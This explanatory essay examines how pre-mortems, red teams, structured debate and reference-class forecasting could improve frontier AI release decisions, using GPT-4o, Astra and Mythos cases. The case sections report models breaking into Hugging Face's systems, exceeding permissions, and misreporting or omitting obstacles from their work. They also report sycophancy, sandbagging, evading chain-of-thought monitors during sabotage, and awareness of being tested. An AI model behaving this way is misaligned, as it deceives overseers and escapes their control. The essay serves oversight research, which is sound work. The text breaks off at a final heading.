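# Evidence on pre-mortems, red teams and structured debate for AI model release decisions

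## What a release decision is and how a review can improve it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The company that trains it, the developer, makes a release decision when it chooses whether people outside the company may use the model and on what terms. The review is everything the developer does beforehand to find out whether the model is safe enough, such as running tests, bringing in outside testers and arguing about the results.

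Psychologists, project planners and intelligence analysts have devised techniques to reduce errors in large decisions, including pre-mortems, red teams and structured debate. Most of the evidence on these techniques comes from students, engineers and public works projects, and almost none comes from model releases. Readers therefore have to ask two separate questions about each study: what the researchers measured, and how much of the measured effect a developer could expect to see.

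### What the developer chooses between

In April 2026 Anthropic released its model Claude Mythos Preview only to partner organisations that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity work. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own, an ability as useful to attackers as to defenders. Two months later, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public with strong safeguards, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #172*.

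A developer can also delay. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quoted an essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described pausing the general release of new frontier models until the company had better misuse classifiers, the programs that detect harmful use. (The six weeks in the headline seem to be another matter. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reported for the Associated Press that they apply to training.)

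The remaining option is cancellation. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but confirmed in late September that it would not. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained that the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what people had asked of it without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model*). Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, called the same decision a delay. Cancellation and delay are hard to tell apart when a developer shelves one version and carries on with the next.

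In practice, developers make these choices in stages. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) describes a typical path that starts with internal use, extends to trusted outside testers and then to selected products or countries, and ends with general availability. It counts seven developers that disclose their stages. Some developers also publish the weights, the numbers that make up the model, so that others can run it. The Chinese developer Moonshot opened hosted access to its Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026). The order matters because a developer can switch off hosted access but cannot recall weights that others have downloaded.

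Who gets access to a model first may matter as much as whether anyone gets it. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models release as a game in which a laboratory sets the terms of access, then a defender and an attacker race to patch or exploit the same software flaws. Only early access for the defender gives it an advantage, because public release equips both sides equally and an embargo leaves both with the previous generation. A panel of language models, standing in for experts, supplied the capability figures, so the result is better evidence about the structure of the problem than about how long the head start should be.

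### What is on the table

The Mythos Preview system card is more than 240 pages long. It covers trials of whether the model helps people with virology protocols, attacks by expert testers, automated audits of behaviour, a staff survey, reports from pilot use, analyses of the model's internal workings and tests by outside organisations. Some sections examine whether the results in the other sections can be trusted, since a model may recognise that it is being tested or may underperform on purpose.

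There is no agreed way to combine test scores, usage data, incident reports and human trials, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists this as an unsolved problem. There is little or no historical data on rare and severe harms. Developers also tend to judge each risk separately and leave the overall verdict implicit. In the end, a group of people has to form a judgment. Under one developer's rules, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a leadership team asks for more testing, requires further fixes or approves the model.

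### Two ways to be wrong

The developer can err by releasing a model with a serious flaw, meaning one that would have stopped the release if the developer had known about it, or by holding back a sound model. A flawed release may harm people who never used the model, such as the owner of a hacked computer. If the developer holds back a sound model, it loses revenue, and everyone else loses whatever good the model would have done. Landolt and colleagues mention that Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser. If Anthropic had given the model to nobody, some of those vulnerabilities would probably have stayed open longer. The benefit of withholding a model can also shrink quickly if another laboratory releases an adequate substitute.

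Releasing a flawed model tends to cause incidents, but withholding a sound one doesn't, so a developer that is too cautious gets little evidence of it. A review that only becomes stricter stops more flawed models but also holds back more sound ones. To reduce both errors, the review has to get better at telling flawed models from sound ones.

### What each technique is for

Some failures get through because nobody thought of them. In a pre-mortem, the leader tells a team that its plan has already failed, and each member writes down why. A red team is a group that attacks something to find its weaknesses. It may try to push the model into harmful behaviour or, in a different exercise with the same name, attack the launch plan and the reasoning behind it.

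Other failures get through because somebody thought of them but kept quiet. The pre-mortem also helps with this, since people write alone before anyone speaks. A devil's advocate is assigned to argue against the favoured option, whatever they believe, while an authentic dissenter argues against it because they disagree with it. In dialectical inquiry, one side must go beyond criticism and defend a full alternative plan built on opposite assumptions. For example, it might argue for launching to defenders only, on the assumption that attackers will get past the safeguards.

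Reviewers may also see a piece of evidence but give it too little weight, as when a worrying test result is on page 90 of a file that everyone has agreed is reassuring. Methods for weighing evidence require reviewers to state how much more likely each finding would be if the model had a serious flaw than if it were sound. The methods then use a rule to combine these judgments.

The last weakness is overconfidence. Reference-class forecasting predicts a case from the recorded outcomes of similar past cases, which draws attention away from the attractive details of the current one. A decision journal is a dated record of a decision, its reasons and its forecasts, written before the outcome and checked afterwards. With enough entries, a reader can see the writer's calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen.

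### Honest error and deliberate error

Most of these techniques assume that participants want to reach an accurate judgment. *From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) gives reasons to doubt this. In its data on large transport projects, rail lines cost on average 44.7% more than forecast and carried 51.4% fewer passengers. The forecasts erred toward optimism on average, and cost forecasts had not become more accurate in 70 years. If poor data were to blame, the errors would scatter around zero and shrink as methods improved.

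Flyvbjerg offers two explanations. Optimism bias is an honest tendency to expect better results than the record supports. Strategic misrepresentation is when people deliberately present a plan as better or safer than they believe it is, to get it approved. As political and organisational pressure rises, misrepresentation explains more and optimism explains less. Flyvbjerg's *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) proposes that in big projects that top management watches closely, bias is likely to be mainly strategic, though honest optimism is probably present too. A frontier release looks like that sort of project, but applying the proposition to AI developers is an extrapolation from railways and bridges.

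The distinction matters because the two problems need different remedies. A pre-mortem may change the mind of an engineer who has honestly underestimated a risk, but a manager who already knows the risk and wants the launch learns nothing from it and can list only harmless reasons for failure. Changed incentives, or scrutiny from someone with no stake in the launch, might influence that manager. Flyvbjerg argues that reference-class forecasting avoids both problems by relying on the recorded outcomes of similar past cases. That seems right only if the interested party does not choose which cases count as similar.

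A third explanation is selection. Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Optimism bias in project appraisal*, showed that it can produce the pattern even when planners are neither optimistic nor dishonest. Suppose that every forecast is unbiased but imprecise, and that planners build the projects with the best forecasts. The chosen projects will include a disproportionate number whose forecasts were too good by chance, so on average they will do worse than forecast. Similarly, if a developer tests several versions of a model and releases the one with the best safety scores, that version should on average be somewhat less safe than its scores indicate. New tests on the chosen version would correct for this, but urging developers to be honest would not.

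### The ladder of outcomes

Researchers who report that a technique "works" may have measured very different things. In rough order from the easiest to measure to the most worth knowing, they are:

1. the number of reasons people produce for a possible failure;
2. people's confidence in the plan;
3. the quality of the plan, as raters judge it;
4. the accuracy of people's judgment, checked against what happened;
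5. whether anyone acts differently;
6. whether results in the world are better.

Research on the pre-mortem shows how easily a finding can be overstated. *The premortem*, by Collins, looks at the one study that the psychologist Gary Klein cited in his 2007 article setting out the method. In that 1989 study, people who imagined that an event had already happened gave about 30% more reasons for it, but the researchers did not assess whether the reasons were any good. Klein described the result as a 30% gain in the ability to identify reasons correctly. In later experiments that Collins describes, confidence fell, and an expert panel's ratings of the quality of risks and plan changes rose.

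The steps can fail separately. The extra reasons on a longer list may be trivial. Lower confidence makes people more accurate only if they were too confident before, and it makes a team that was rightly sure of a sound model less accurate. A plan that raters admire can still fail. An accurate judgment may also leave the decision unchanged, as in a story of Daniel Kahneman's that Flyvbjerg retells. A team writing a school curriculum expected to finish within 30 months. Then its own expert recalled that about 40% of comparable teams had never finished and that the rest had needed at least seven years. The team carried on and took eight more years, and schools rarely used the result. Finally, people may wrongly act on a warning, which for a developer means holding back a sound model.

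### When a review can change the decision

A small calculation shows where changed action comes from. The figures are invented. Suppose that 10% of models at this stage have a serious flaw, that the review raises an alarm on 60% of flawed models, and that it also raises a false alarm on 20% of sound ones. For 1,000 models the counts are:

| | Alarm | Clean result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed models | 60 | 40 | 100 |
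| Sound models | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Total | 240 | 760 | 1,000 |

The chance of a serious flaw is 60 in 240, or 25%, after an alarm and 40 in 760, or about 5%, after a clean result. Suppose the developer will stop a release if the chance of a flaw exceeds 20%. Without a review, it would release, because the chance is 10%. With a review, it stops after an alarm and releases after a clean result, so the review can change the decision. A developer that stops only above 50% releases after either result. For that developer, the review is a ritual, a step that people carry out as prescribed but that has no realistic chance of changing the decision.

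Doctors have used this reasoning for decades. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, a 1980 paper by Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, advises ordering a test only when the probability of disease lies in a middle range, where the result could change the treatment. In the example here, the review can change the decision only if the developer's stopping point lies between about 5% and 25%.

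The probability of a flaw at which a developer would stop a release also implies how bad it considers releasing a flawed model compared with holding back a sound one. Let *L* be the loss from the first error and *C* the loss from the second. If the probability of a flaw is *p*, holding back is better when *p* × *L* exceeds (1 − *p*) × *C*, which happens when *p* is above *C* / (*C* + *L*). Stopping at 20% therefore means treating a flawed release as four times as bad as a needless hold. Stopping at 50% means treating them as equally bad, which is hard to defend if the flaw could gravely harm outsiders.

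Given that position, though, ignoring the alarm is consistent. If a bad release and a needless hold are equally bad, releasing everything produces 100 errors per 1,000 models, while following the review produces 220, because it holds back 180 sound models. If a bad release is four times as bad, following the review still reduces the total loss only modestly, from 400 units to 340, where a needless hold counts as one unit.

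Even if the review caught every flawed model, an alarm would not be enough to stop a release by the developer whose threshold is a 50% chance of a flaw. With false alarms still raised on 20% of sound models, an alarm would mean a 36% chance of a flaw. If the catch rate stayed at 60%, the false alarm rate would have to fall below about 7% for an alarm to pass the threshold. An alarm from the original review would also pass it if past cases suggested that 30% of such models were flawed, because the chance of a flaw would then be 56%.

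The threshold for acting also depends on the response, because a developer loses less from a short delay to investigate than from cancellation. If the loss is a fifth as large and the delay gives the developer time to find and repair the flaw, the developer with the 50% threshold for cancelling should delay at about 17%, so an alarm at 25% is enough to justify a delay.

All of this assumes that alarms reach the person who decides. Suppose that staff who want the launch withhold half of them, true and false alike. An alarm that gets through still means a 25% chance of a problem, but a clean result now means about 8% instead of 5%. The decision-maker cannot know about the withheld alarms and so still reads a clean result as 5%.

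## How developers decide, and what recent release decisions show

A warning can stop a release only if it reaches someone with the power to act on it. At OpenAI that person is the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Others advise and oversee, and the company has published rules on what each may do.

### Who recommends, who decides and who oversees

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders from different departments, advises on release. Its members read a report on what the model can do and, if the model is dangerous enough to need special safeguards, a second report on those safeguards. They can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or recommend stronger safeguards or different terms of release. The chief executive or a delegate then makes the decision and accepts any remaining risk. A board committee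 can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

The group depends on the leaders it advises. They appoint its members to one-year terms and choose its chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. They can also go ahead without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". When the group wants more done, it is supposed to look for steps that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". OpenAI promises to document the group's reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation. An executive who overruled the group would therefore have trouble hiding it from employees, though employees have no vote on the release.

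These rules cover only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The company tracks three kinds of ability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In each, a model can reach a High level or a more dangerous Critical level. A High model needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release, and a Critical model needs them during development too. OpenAI attaches no probability to that phrase, so although the framework specifies who judges and what they read, it doesn't say how likely a serious flaw must be before they should stop a release.

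For Critical models, OpenAI must also halt development until it has specified the safeguards and security such a model requires. In April 2025 it had not yet specified these because none of its models had reached that level, and it expected to update the framework before one did. The framework was still in force a year later, when OpenAI (2026) called it the foundation of its approach and published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how its practices fit Californian and European law.

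Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gives the main role to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy. Under the 2025 version, they decided whether a model's safeguards were adequate. Before going ahead, they had to share the decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board. The third version, from February 2026, centres on Risk Reports, in which the company regularly sets out what its models could do, what protects against it and how much risk remains. In some circumstances, outside experts review a report with few or no redactions. Because a report can cover several models, these experts are better placed to criticise the company's general reasoning than to stop a particular launch.

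The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a model's risk is acceptable. Once a model reaches one of the framework's critical capability levels, Google may make it generally available only after the appropriate governance function finds the safety case adequate. An earlier version from the same year gave examples of internal councils that could give such approval. Outsiders can therefore learn that these releases need approval, but it is harder for them to find out who approved a particular model.

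All three companies make the final release decision themselves. Their rules also leave out many possible problems. A tendency to flatter users, for example, is not one of the three abilities OpenAI tracks, so the company has to catch it in a different, less formal review.

### What case reports can tell

Published rules describe who may stop a release, but only a handful of accounts describe what people did in the weeks before one. OpenAI wrote or supplied most of the accounts used here and chose what to include. Developers tend to explain a decision publicly when a release has gone wrong or when they have held something back. Ordinary launches are therefore missing, and so are near misses, where someone caught a serious flaw at the last moment or a flaw got through but happened to do no harm.

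Nobody can rerun a release decision with a pre-mortem added. A case can show where a warning got lost, and a reader can then ask which technique is meant to address that problem. Whether the technique would have worked is a guess, which is easier to make once the outcome is known.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the year after launching GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, OpenAI released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. One of these, released on 24 and 25 April 2025, made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. A week later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave an unusually frank account of how this had happened.

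The review had four main parts. Staff ran automated tests of ability and personality. Experienced model designers talked to the model at length, in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". Safety tests, which could block a launch, mostly covered harm that a malicious user might do. Finally, the company ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users got the new version while others kept the old one.

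The automated tests looked good and the users liked the model, but some expert testers had said its behaviour felt slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style and did not explicitly name sycophancy, although people at OpenAI had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for some time. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. Researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not yet part of the launch process.

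The decision-makers at OpenAI knew that testers were uneasy about the update. OpenAI says they had to choose whether to withhold it because of subjective impressions, even though the measurements were positive. They released it, mainly because of the signals from users. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Staff changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

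The testers had spoken up and the decision-makers had heard them, so the failure was in how the decision-makers weighed the findings. They gave the A/B test with users far too much weight. People will probably say they like a model that flatters them, so a good result was likely whether or not the update had this flaw. In training, OpenAI had also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it later judged had helped to cause the sycophancy. The A/B test used the same kind of ratings, so OpenAI was to some extent checking the model with a measure that had contributed to the problem.

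Some invented figures show the difference in weight. Suppose one update in ten has a serious personality flaw of this sort, and users would like 90% of the flawed updates and 80% of the sound ones. A favourable user test result then raises the chance of a flaw only from 10% to 11%. Suppose also that expert testers feel uneasy about half of the flawed updates and 15% of the sound ones. If, among flawed updates and among sound ones, their unease is independent of the users' ratings, it raises the chance from 11% to about 29%. That would not justify cancelling for a developer that stops only above 50%, but it would justify a short delay, which in the earlier example was worth it from about 17%.

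A delay of this kind does not seem to have been a prominent option. OpenAI describes the choice as one between launching and withholding, and only later planned an extra phase in which volunteers would try some models before launch. Testers had already complained, so a week of conversations aimed at finding out what felt wrong might have been enough to identify the problem.

The weak point in this argument is the 15% figure. If experienced testers feel uneasy about half of sound updates, as they do about half of flawed ones, their unease carries no information and the chance of a flaw stays at 11%. OpenAI has not published how often its testers raised similar doubts about updates that turned out fine. A decision journal with an entry for each launch would eventually show how often this happens, but at five updates a year it would take a long time. OpenAI also wrote its account after the rollback,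 when the meaning of a vague remark about tone seemed obvious in hindsight.

A pre-mortem might have helped in a different way. The testers sensed a problem they couldn't name, and other employees knew about sycophancy but not that this version had it. If both groups had been asked before release to imagine that the update had been withdrawn after three days and to write down why, somebody might have connected their answers. A devil's advocate would have had less to contribute, because an objection had already been raised and what was missing was an explanation of why it still held despite the favourable numbers.

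OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy to its launch process. It also promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the concerns are based on impressions and user tests look good. Before April 2025, it had used its hallucination and deception tests more to track general progress than to stop releases. Seventeen months later, it gave deception as one of its reasons for cancelling a release.

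### The slowdown and limited release of Astra

Astra came up for review shortly after another unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking test called ExploitGym. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Fried, 2026) reported that OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards for the test. After the break-in, the company paused some of its frontier training for two weeks, including part of Astra's.

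On the night of 6 August 2026, after several days of new test results, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. On 18 August, it added in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its largest planned training run was still on hold, and estimated that its new monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work. Fortune (2026) later quoted a spokesperson who put the delay to Astra's release at "a certain number of weeks".

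By 1 September the company was sure of the rating, and it published its evidence in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on a public test of writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws. Because its training data might have included those flaws, staff built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra scored 39% on the new test and the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%, according to the launch post, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. During that test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In trials led by experts, it escaped the protections of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

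OpenAI released the model to a limited set of organisations on 3 September and to paying customers over the following days. The general version helped with tasks such as reviewing and patching code but refused more advanced work, such as writing an exploit to prove that a flaw is real. A small group of testers got access to the advanced abilities. Fortune reported that the early users included the US government and companies in a trusted-access programme, and OpenAI planned to let in more defenders later.

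Evidence about the safeguards outweighed the danger. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a test, inspired by the Hugging Face break-in, that gave models very hard or impossible hacking tasks and left a forbidden shortcut available. GPT-5.6 Sol tried the shortcut in about half of the trials (56% in OpenAI's account of 1 September, 48% in the launch post), and Astra never did.

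On the day of release, OpenAI also published less reassuring evidence. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. Developers check a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, for signs of bad intentions. Astra had more control over this text and was less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being caught, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage. OpenAI said that these results came mainly from tests in which it had instructed the model to hide, and that Astra broke fewer rules overall.

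The perfect score on the shortcut test is hard to interpret because both a well-behaved model and a badly behaved model that realised it was being tested would leave the shortcut alone. The more likely the second possibility is, the less a clean result counts, and that likelihood is harder to estimate when a model can keep its suspicions out of its written reasoning. OpenAI moved towards this view on 9 September, six days after the release, when it amended its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to point out that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. The amended card also tells readers to take the model's awareness of being tested into account.

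That correction could have come before the launch, because it needed no new experiment. Someone only had to ask what each test would have shown if the model were unsafe, which methods for weighing evidence require people to do. The UK's AI Security Institute later reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

Two OpenAI researchers, Tomek Korbak and Marcus Williams, disagreed with the company's optimism. Forkast, a trade publication, reported that they had publicly voiced deep concern about the loss of monitorability. But it also reported that monitors that looked only at the models' actions, not their reasoning, did better with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol. None of the published accounts describes what the researchers told the decision-makers before the launch, or what answer they got. They look like authentic dissenters, but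 a reader cannot tell whether their dissent was part of the review.

OpenAI's rules worked well for judging Astra's capabilities but poorly for judging its safeguards. The company had described the Critical level in April 2025, long before anyone had an Astra launch date to protect. People could therefore compare the model's results with a description that hadn't been written for the occasion, and the comparison led to a real slowdown. OpenAI had no such description of adequate safeguards for a Critical model. It was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and two weeks later it judged Astra's safeguards sufficient. It had set new security requirements in the meantime, but it did so while an important product was waiting, and that pressure may draw even honest people towards a standard the product can meet.

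Dialectical inquiry might also have been useful here, because the difficult question was on what terms to release the model. Somebody could have argued for a complete alternative plan, such as giving the full model to many defenders for two months before the public got any version of it. The argument for this plan is that OpenAI's restrictions also limited defenders. Fried reported that the company acknowledged the restrictions would block some legitimate security work, and that the researcher Fouad Matin said the same abilities could make attackers more effective without safeguards. But each extra week would have kept everyone else from using a model that was more capable and, by OpenAI's measurements, better behaved.

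Anthropic had chosen something closer to that alternative when it gave its partners Claude Mythos Preview about two months before releasing a model of the same class to the public. Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, described the company as "deliberately more conservative" with the later release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Both developers knew that their models could find and exploit unknown flaws, and both responded by restricting access. They differed in how many defenders got a head start and how long it lasted. Neither company has shown that its choice led to fewer successful attacks, which would be difficult to show because the models, safeguards and timing all differed.

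### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

Less than four weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI cancelled the October launch of its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Gangwar (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* that the company had expected a major improvement, especially on tasks the model handles without human help. The public account comes largely from Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, who explained the decision to the Wall Street Journal, and other outlets repeated her explanation. This account is much less detailed than OpenAI's own posts about GPT-4o and the first Astra.

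Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that the new model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One tested whether it stayed within its permissions, and the other whether it reported its actions truthfully. The two weaknesses are more dangerous together, because an agent that oversteps its permissions and then conceals it is harder to stop. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes a statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

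This time OpenAI heeded the warning, despite strong commercial reasons to launch. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, pointed out that the company held its annual developer conference the day after the news broke and that some users were already promising to switch to Anthropic's models. Nobody outside the company can be certain why the GPT-4o case ended differently, but four differences between the cases may explain it.

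1. The bad news came as test results. In 2025 it had come as a feeling, which had to compete with numbers.
2. The tests compared the model with its predecessor, so people could see that it was worse without first agreeing how good a model has to be.
3. OpenAI had recent reasons to think that serious flaws were common. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face and had reached Australian government medical data. In the earlier example, a worse record of past cases raised the chance of a flaw after an alarm from 25% to 56%.
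4. Holding back was comparatively cheap. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra that same month and two further models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the week before, so customers had something new to use.

The recent incidents and the other new product have nothing to do with the quality of the review. A developer with the same test results but neither of those might have launched. One cancellation is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI's process would stop the next flawed model under conditions less favourable to cancelling.

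Jackson anticipated, and mostly rejected, the suspicion that such announcements are advertising, which some people hold because a model too dangerous to sell sounds impressive. Many people who build these systems believe in the dangers, and investors had been responding badly to talk of safety problems. Jackson objected instead that a private company should not be making this decision at all, because it has every financial incentive to get it wrong and its competitors may be less careful. A better pre-mortem would not answer that objection, because these techniques address how well the decision-maker is informed rather than who holds the power to decide.

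If the published account is right, the tests found the problem and the leadership acted, so any technique would have had less to add than in the other cases. A way to check whether the decision was correct is still missing, because a shelved model causes no incidents among customers whether the decision was right or wrong. OpenAI could have kept a decision journal for the unreleased model, recording how often it expected the model to deceive people in ordinary use, then kept testing it in secure conditions to see whether the poor results held up.

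The cancellation turned out to be narrow. Jackson reported that OpenAI intended to keep building on the same base model, and another model in the series, GPT-6.1 Terra, got its own safety documentation in late October, in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, so customers expecting an October launch waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer for the next Astra. During that time, SecureBio found that an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra, with one layer of protection switched off, rarely refused requests for help in evading biological screening. After SecureBio pointed this out, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused them all (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026).

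OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra behaved much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it described its work. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) drew attention to this and to signs that the model was more aware of being tested and, in some tests, better at evading monitors. Leaving out obstacles is a problem of honest reporting, one of the two areas in which GPT-6.1 Astra had done badly. GPT-6.2 Astra may well have been much better than the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, but the accounts of the cancellation give no passing score, so outsiders cannot tell whether the newer model met the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra had missed or whether OpenAI had lowered it. They could have checked if OpenAI had set a passing score before running the tests and published it with the results.

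## Starting from past cases with reference-class forecasting

The calculations so far have assumed that one model in ten has a serious flaw. A real developer would have to estimate that figure, which strongly affects how likely an alarm is to indicate a serious flaw. Reference-class forecasting estimates it from the outcomes of similar past cases, before anyone looks closely at the present one.

### The procedure

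Flyvbjerg sets out three steps. The forecaster first chooses a class of similar past cases, broad enough for statistics but narrow enough for a fair comparison. They then collect the outcomes and work out how often each occurred. Finally, they place the present case in that distribution. Project managers may depart from the result only if they have evidence that they estimate significantly better than the earlier planners did. Confidence in the current plan isn't such evidence, since the earlier planners were presumably confident too.

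The idea goes back to 1979, when the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued that people forecast from the details of the case in front of them and neglect the record of similar cases. These two approaches are now known as the inside view and the outside view. Kahneman and Tversky thought this tendency was perhaps the largest source of error in forecasting. They also found that people who know about such an error are still tempted to make it, which is a reason to have a fixed procedure and not just a warning.

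Flyvbjerg recounts an experiment in which new college students expected, on average, to do better than 84% of their peers. Another group answered questions about their own and their peers' entrance scores before making the same prediction. This group's average rating was 20% lower, though still too high.

Training can teach people to look for such comparisons. In forecasting tournaments on world politics sponsored by US intelligence agencies, Welton Chang and colleagues gave some volunteers less than an hour of training, including how to use comparison classes. Over four years, the trained forecasters' error scores were 6% to 11% lower than those of an untrained group. The course also taught other habits, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from comparison classes.

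### From psychology to transport budgets

In 2003 the UK Treasury told officials to correct for optimism by using data from past projects. The Department for Transport hired Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI to work out the corrections, known as uplifts, which planners add to their estimated costs. For roads, they had records of 172 completed projects. Planners who accept an even chance of going over budget on a road should add 15%, those who accept a one-in-five chance should add 32%, and those who accept a one-in-ten chance should add 45%. The corresponding figures for rail are 40%, 57% and 68%. From August 2004, local authorities seeking government money for transport projects had to allow for optimism in this way.

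Two months later, the consulting firm Ove Arup became the first to use the uplifts, when it reviewed a proposed Edinburgh tram line for a committee of the Scottish Parliament. The promoter had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25% for contingency and optimism, bringing the total to about £320 million. Arup applied the rail uplifts to the same base cost and estimated that the project needed a budget of £357 million for an even chance of staying within it, or £400 million for an 80% chance. The rules allowed a smaller uplift if the promoter had strong evidence of better risk management, but Arup found the case for one weak. The Edinburgh Tram Inquiry later asked Flyvbjerg for a report on risk and optimism bias, according to its *Public Hearing Transcript for Witness Bent Flyvbjerg* (2018).

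### What the fall from 38% to 5% means

After the UK adopted these rules, the average cost overrun on large projects fell from 38% to 5%. The 38% comes from a 2002 study for the Treasury of 50 large public projects. The 5% comes from Park (2021), *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, which covers 39 UK transport projects approved after 2003 and finished before 2019. Park could not re-examine comparable older projects because the government had not kept the records.

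Some of this fall comes simply from setting higher budgets. If planners estimate £100 million for a project and it costs £138 million, the overrun is 38%. If they raise the budget to £131 million before work starts and the project still costs £138 million, the overrun is 5%. The higher budget is still an improvement, because it is a better forecast and a minister can compare the project fairly with others. But the smaller overrun does not show that the project itself went better.

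The mix of projects also changed, from various kinds of public project in the earlier study to mostly roads in Park's (35 of 39), and roads tend to overrun less. *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (Oxford Global Projects, 2020), a consultancy report, found that 202 UK road projects cost on average 20% more than their base estimates, which leave out any allowance for risk. If planners had added the recommended 15% to each of those estimates, the average overrun would have been about 4% (120 divided by 115). Park's road projects overran by 4.7%, which is roughly what we would expect if the uplift changed the budgets and nothing else changed. This is only a rough check, because the 202 projects probably include some from before the reform and some from after it.

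To allow for general improvements over time, Park also looked at 68 US transport projects from the same period. Their planners had used Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws possible costs thousands of times from ranges that people have specified. The UK budgets were supposed to be sufficient for 50% of projects and were sufficient for 62%. The US budgets were supposed to be sufficient for 70% but were sufficient for only 53%. The UK surplus could easily be luck, since it means that 24 of 39 budgets were sufficient instead of the expected 19 or 20. Luck is a less likely explanation for the US shortfall. Allowances based on past projects therefore seem to have been more realistic than allowances based on people's own ranges, but the two countries differ in much more than their forecasting methods. Park also had to leave out projects that sponsors had cancelled, which probably included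 many of the worst.

Even a correct average leaves a lot of uncertainty about an individual project. Park's UK projects ranged from 58% under budget to 176% over it. An uplift is the same for every project in the class, so it can't show which ones will go wrong. Similarly, reviewers of AI models could use a reference class to decide how worried to be at the start, but they would need evidence about the particular model to judge whether it is flawed.

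Park also asked whether the method works against strategic misrepresentation. Flyvbjerg thinks it has little potential where misrepresentation is the main problem, because promoters don't want accurate forecasts. Kahneman told Park that it should help there too if an independent agency does the checking, and Park concluded that the UK results support Kahneman. A compulsory uplift corrects a low estimate whatever its cause, at least until promoters learn to start lower. A promoter who wants a final figure of £100 million and expects an uplift of 15% can submit £87 million. *Reference class forecasting*, a 2025 review of 61 articles by Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, cites several studies that warn of this kind of manipulation.

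### Tests against other methods

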